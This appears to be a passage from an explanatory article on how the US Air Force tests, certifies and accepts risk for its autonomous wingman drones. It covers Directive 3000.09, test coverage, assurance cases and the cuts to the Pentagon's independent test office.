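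An autopilot that has the wrong weight for the drone will also miscalculate its stall speed, which rises with the square root of the weight. If the drone is 20% heavier than the autopilot calculates, its real stall speed is about 9.5% higher than the autopilot's figure. A liftoff planned for 10% above stall speed would then have a real margin of less than half a percent.

The published accounts do not state how large the error was or how it brought the aircraft down, so these examples show only why such an error is dangerous.

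### Risk in testing and risk in operations

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force executive responsible for fighters and advanced aircraft, argued that the response to the crash supported the programme's approach. Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* quotes him as saying the programme aims to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", which lets the Air Force field the aircraft sooner.

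There is a strong case for this. The crash destroyed one uncrewed aircraft and stopped flight tests of that model for about six weeks, but ground work continued and Anduril's aircraft kept flying. The same week, ordinary airmen rather than engineers or test pilots flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base to learn how to deploy it. A slower programme might not have found the fault any earlier. The British Army waited years for Watchkeeper, partly because of software certification, and still lost five of the aircraft.

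Helfrich also said that the team had "pushed the envelope", which is harder to accept without more detail. The aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, a routine part of every flight, and engineers have calculated weight and balance since the earliest aeroplanes. The flight may have involved an unusual load or some other new condition. If it didn't, simulating a take-off with each planned load would have been a much cheaper way to look for the fault.

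Accepting risk in testing reduces risk in operations only if the Air Force waits for the important test results. It awarded the production contracts 27 days after announcing the YFQ-42A's return to flight, and five months before that aircraft first fired a missile. Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that the first Ohio-built Fury left the production line in July. This overlap between testing and production does little harm if later tests reveal a software fault, because engineers can update aircraft already built, but a weakness in the wing or weapons bay would be much more expensive to fix.

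Crashes are also unusually easy to learn from, because everyone knows that one has happened and investigators have a reason to find the cause. If the mission software sometimes mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy, the drone might still land safely after a test with digital targets. The engineers wouldn't discover the error unless they had created that situation and checked the software's decision. Helfrich's argument is therefore stronger for flight software than for mission autonomy.

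Anyone who counts a crash as support for an argument also needs to say what result would count against it. One possible measure is the rate of serious software faults per flight. The Air Force could reasonably claim to be learning if that rate fell as the programme went on, but if each new load or manoeuvre produced another basic error, it would be taking the same risk repeatedly.

### When a drone becomes an autonomous weapon

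The main American policy for armed drones of this kind is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department's September 2025 guidebook quotes the directive's definitions and test rules.

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. A wingman that fires at an aircraft its operator chose is semi-autonomous by this definition, even if it flew itself into position.

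Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The 2023 text exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode, along with some defensive systems. It also allows the deputy secretary to waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

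A-GRA complicates this distinction, because new mission software could turn a semi-autonomous aircraft into an autonomous weapon without visibly changing the aircraft. The directive partly addresses this with rules for retesting. After initial operational testing, any change must undergo appropriate checks that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Testers must look for new operating states and test each one as the Pentagon's director of operational testing requires. Changes to the "state transition matrix", which lists how the system can move between states, may require new operational tests of the whole system.

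Suppose a wingman has five states: escort, search, wait, attack and return. In the approved software, it can enter "attack" only from "wait", where it holds until the operator gives permission. An update adds a direct route from "search" to "attack" for use when the data link fails. This route lets the aircraft attack without permission, but a tester who checked the states one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each state still behaves as before.

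The directive specifies what testers must establish but leaves the methods to other documents. The department's *Manual 5000.101*, from December 2024, covers operational testing, which examines a system in realistic use. One of its strongest provisions requires testers to keep a set of test data that developers never see, in addition to the set they share. The hidden set must include unfamiliar situations and wrong inputs as well as cases like those in the training data, which makes it harder for a supplier to tune its software to the test.

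The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI, which leaves a gap for the wingmen. The manual covers a network that recognises aircraft in sensor images, because such a network is typically trained by supervised learning. If a supplier's software learned its combat tactics by trial and error, the directive would still require rigorous testing, but the manual would provide no procedure for it.

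### Coverage without testing everything

Nobody can test a wingman in every combination of weather, load, terrain and enemy action. The department's guidebook distinguishes the quality, or realism, of each test from the number and variety of tests. Coverage is the range of conditions in which testers understand how the system behaves. It has little to do with code coverage, because a test can run every line of a program while the aircraft flies only in perfect weather.

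Tests trade off quality against variety. A fast simulation can cover an enormous number of scenarios because it simplifies the world, while a live exercise is realistic but can cover very few. The department therefore recommends several kinds of test, starting with single components in simulation and building up to the whole aircraft. The missile shots combined two kinds, using a real aircraft and missile but a digital target.

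Testers can also run fewer tests by choosing combinations carefully. Checking an autopilot at every combination of three levels each of fuel, missile load, speed and turn would take 3⁴ = 81 tests, but nine tests can include every pair of settings.

| Test | Fuel | Missiles | Speed | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | None | Low | Gentle |
| 2 | Full | One | Medium | Moderate |
| 3 | Full | Two | High | Hard |
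| 4 | Half | None | Medium | Hard |
| 5 | Half | One | High | Gentle |
| 6 | Half | Two | Low | Moderate |
| 7 | Low | None | High | Moderate |
| 8 | Low | One | Low | Hard |
| 9 | Low | Two | Medium | Gentle |

If the autopilot always fails with one missile at high speed, test 5 will expose the fault. But the nine tests would miss a fault that appears only with low fuel, one missile and high speed together. An aircraft could easily be in that condition while hurrying home after firing one of its two missiles. Covering all 27 combinations of fuel, missiles and speed would take at least 27 tests, and a learned component may depend on far more than three conditions at once.

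### Certifying one task at a time

The department's guidebook also recommends task-based certification. Like a new pilot, an autonomous aircraft could be approved for a few tasks before moving on to harder ones. Testers would divide each task into smaller parts, set measures such as accuracy and time, and approve only the tasks the aircraft had shown it could be trusted with.

The wingmen's public milestones could fit such a scheme, although they are not certificates.

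| Task | Public evidence | What a certificate might still need |
|---|---|---|
| Take off and land | Flights since 2025, with one crash | Results for every permitted load |
| Fly in formation | Several CCAs flown together | Lost links, bad weather, a neighbour that turns unexpectedly |
| Fire on command | One publicly reported shot by each type | Real targets, jamming, a missile that fails to leave |
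| Choose a target | None in the two missile tests | Senior approval and much broader evidence |

This approach would let the Air Force use a reliable capability while engineers worked on the rest. It would also tie approval to a stated use. The department cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. People made that adaptation and could judge whether it worked. An autonomous aircraft certified only for escort would need new tests before a commander sent it to attack.

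An examiner tests a human pilot on a few manoeuvres and assumes that a pilot who can do each one can sensibly combine them, but that assumption may not hold for software. A wingman could pass separate tests of formation flying and missile release, then swerve towards its neighbour when releasing a missile in formation suddenly changed its balance. Testers therefore need to certify important combinations of tasks too, which brings back some of the coverage problem.

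### An assurance case for the aircraft's weight

Engineers who follow the guidebook build an assurance case, like the one for the Little Bird helicopter, by starting with a broad claim and breaking it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. They must also look for "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong.

Suppose the broad claim is that a wingman can take off from a desert base, fire one missile on command and land without endangering anyone outside the test range. Four smaller claims could support it:

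- The aircraft knows its own weight and centre of gravity.
- Given the right figures, the autopilot keeps the aircraft within its limits.
- The missile leaves only when an operator orders it.
- If the aircraft fails anyway, it comes down inside the range.

After the April crash, the claim about weight deserves its own breakdown.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
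| The starting figures are right | Weigh the aircraft at each wheel with every permitted load | The ground crew fits a different load from the one they enter | Check the load independently before take-off |
| The figures stay right in flight | Compare predicted and measured fuel use; test missile release | The missile sticks after the software records it as gone | Add a sensor that confirms it has left |
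| The autopilot uses the figures correctly | Simulate every load on the real flight computer | One module sends pounds and another expects kilograms | Test the actual messages between modules |
| The aircraft notices a wrong figure | Enter false weights in simulation and on the runway | A weak engine looks like extra weight | Abort the take-off in either case |

Engineers could base the last check on simple physics. If an engine produces 15,000 newtons of thrust, a 3,000 kg aircraft should accelerate at 5 m/s² at the start of its take-off run, ignoring drag and friction. A 3,600 kg aircraft would accelerate at only about 4.2 m/s². The aircraft could compare its measured acceleration with the expected figure and, if it is too low, stop while still on the runway. This check would not reveal a misplaced centre of gravity, so the case would need other evidence for that, such as separate weight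 readings from the nose and main wheels.

The evidence also has to come from independent sources. If engineers copied the weights in the simulator, the autopilot and the test plan from one spreadsheet, comparing the three would not reveal a mistake in the spreadsheet.

The case is valid only for the desert. The last of the four broader claims is that the aircraft would do limited harm there even if it miscalculated its weight, because there are few people to hit. If the Air Force moved the aircraft to a base beside a city, that claim would fail, and the claim about weight would need much stronger support even though the aircraft was unchanged.

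Written arguments like this can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that work on its safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway after decades of successful flying. An assurance case is most useful when someone who would be glad to find a flaw in it reviews it before the decision.

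### Approval that continues in service

Each of these methods describes an aircraft at one moment, but the Air Force designed the programme so that the software could keep changing. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr, Danks and Topcu propose that the authority approve particular uses in particular contexts and revise the list as evidence arrives. A wingman might begin with escort flights over a test range, then be approved for escort over open sea, and lose that approval if its sensors proved unreliable in sea haze.

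American test policy already includes parts of this idea. Under Manual 5000.101, programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new testing after fielding. Testers must support monitoring of the aircraft in service and timely detection of data drift, which occurs when the inputs a system receives no longer resemble its training data. They must also support ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version if it behaves badly.

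Reverting to an earlier software version can cause problems if the aircraft has changed since. If the Air Force has added a missile, for example, the earlier version may lack data on its weight. Engineers therefore have to test the fallback version with the current aircraft and also keep the test evidence up to date.

Software that keeps learning in service would be even harder to approve, because it might have changed since it was tested. The department's guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. It might then avoid a field it could safely cross. It could also lose the ability to handle a rare but important situation that never came up in its daily work.

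The guidebook recommends continuous testing, in which one team tests the system from the earliest development through service and uses each result to shape the next test. The department acknowledges that contracts may not provide for this and that current policy doesn't always support it. The approach also needs useful data, and peacetime flights would reveal much about fuel, engines and landings but little about the best deception tactics an enemy is holding back for a war.

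### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk will remain after all this testing, and a named person has to accept it. Under MIL-STD-882E and the department's acquisition rules, the most senior acquisition official in the service accepts high risks, an executive at about Helfrich's level accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. A representative of the system's users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. The loss of an aircraft worth $10 million or more falls into the worst severity class even if nobody is hurt.

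An autopilot that can destroy the aircraft before anyone can intervene belongs in the most critical software class. If the developer hasn't completed the analysis and testing prescribed for that class, the standard requires the programme to record the software's contribution to risk as high, so the programme manager can't treat the unfinished work as a minor risk. A senior official may still accept that risk, perhaps because the alternative is to send a human pilot into greater danger.

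The official who accepts the risk needs a reliable account of it, and the people most eager to field an aircraft may not be the best ones to give that account. Congress created the Pentagon's independent operational test office in 1983 for this reason. Its director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense and oversees tests the military services carry out.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes adequately.

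Supporters of faster fielding point out that delay also puts people at risk, because a wingman that arrives two years late can't protect anyone in the meantime. Testers also can't learn how a squadron will use the aircraft until a squadron has it. The services have their own test organisations, so a smaller central office doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests. The cuts alone don't show that anyone tested the wingmen less thoroughly.

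But the cuts came as the office's work was growing. It wrote Manual 5000.101 less than six months before Hegseth's order, and its director approves exceptions to the manual for programmes the office oversees. Directive 3000.09 also relies on the director to decide how much retesting a changed weapon needs. If three suppliers each updated their mission software four times a year for two types of aircraft, the office would have 24 new combinations to consider every year. A small staff could examine a few closely or all of them briefly, and the speed that A-GRA makes possible would push it towards examining them briefly.

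The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would release limited details after the Emerald Flag exercise in December, and would not comment beforehand on its test plans or desired outcomes. Secrecy is reasonable for a combat aircraft, since an enemy could exploit its weaknesses, but it means that only people with access to the plans can check whether the Air Force set its pass marks before it saw the results.
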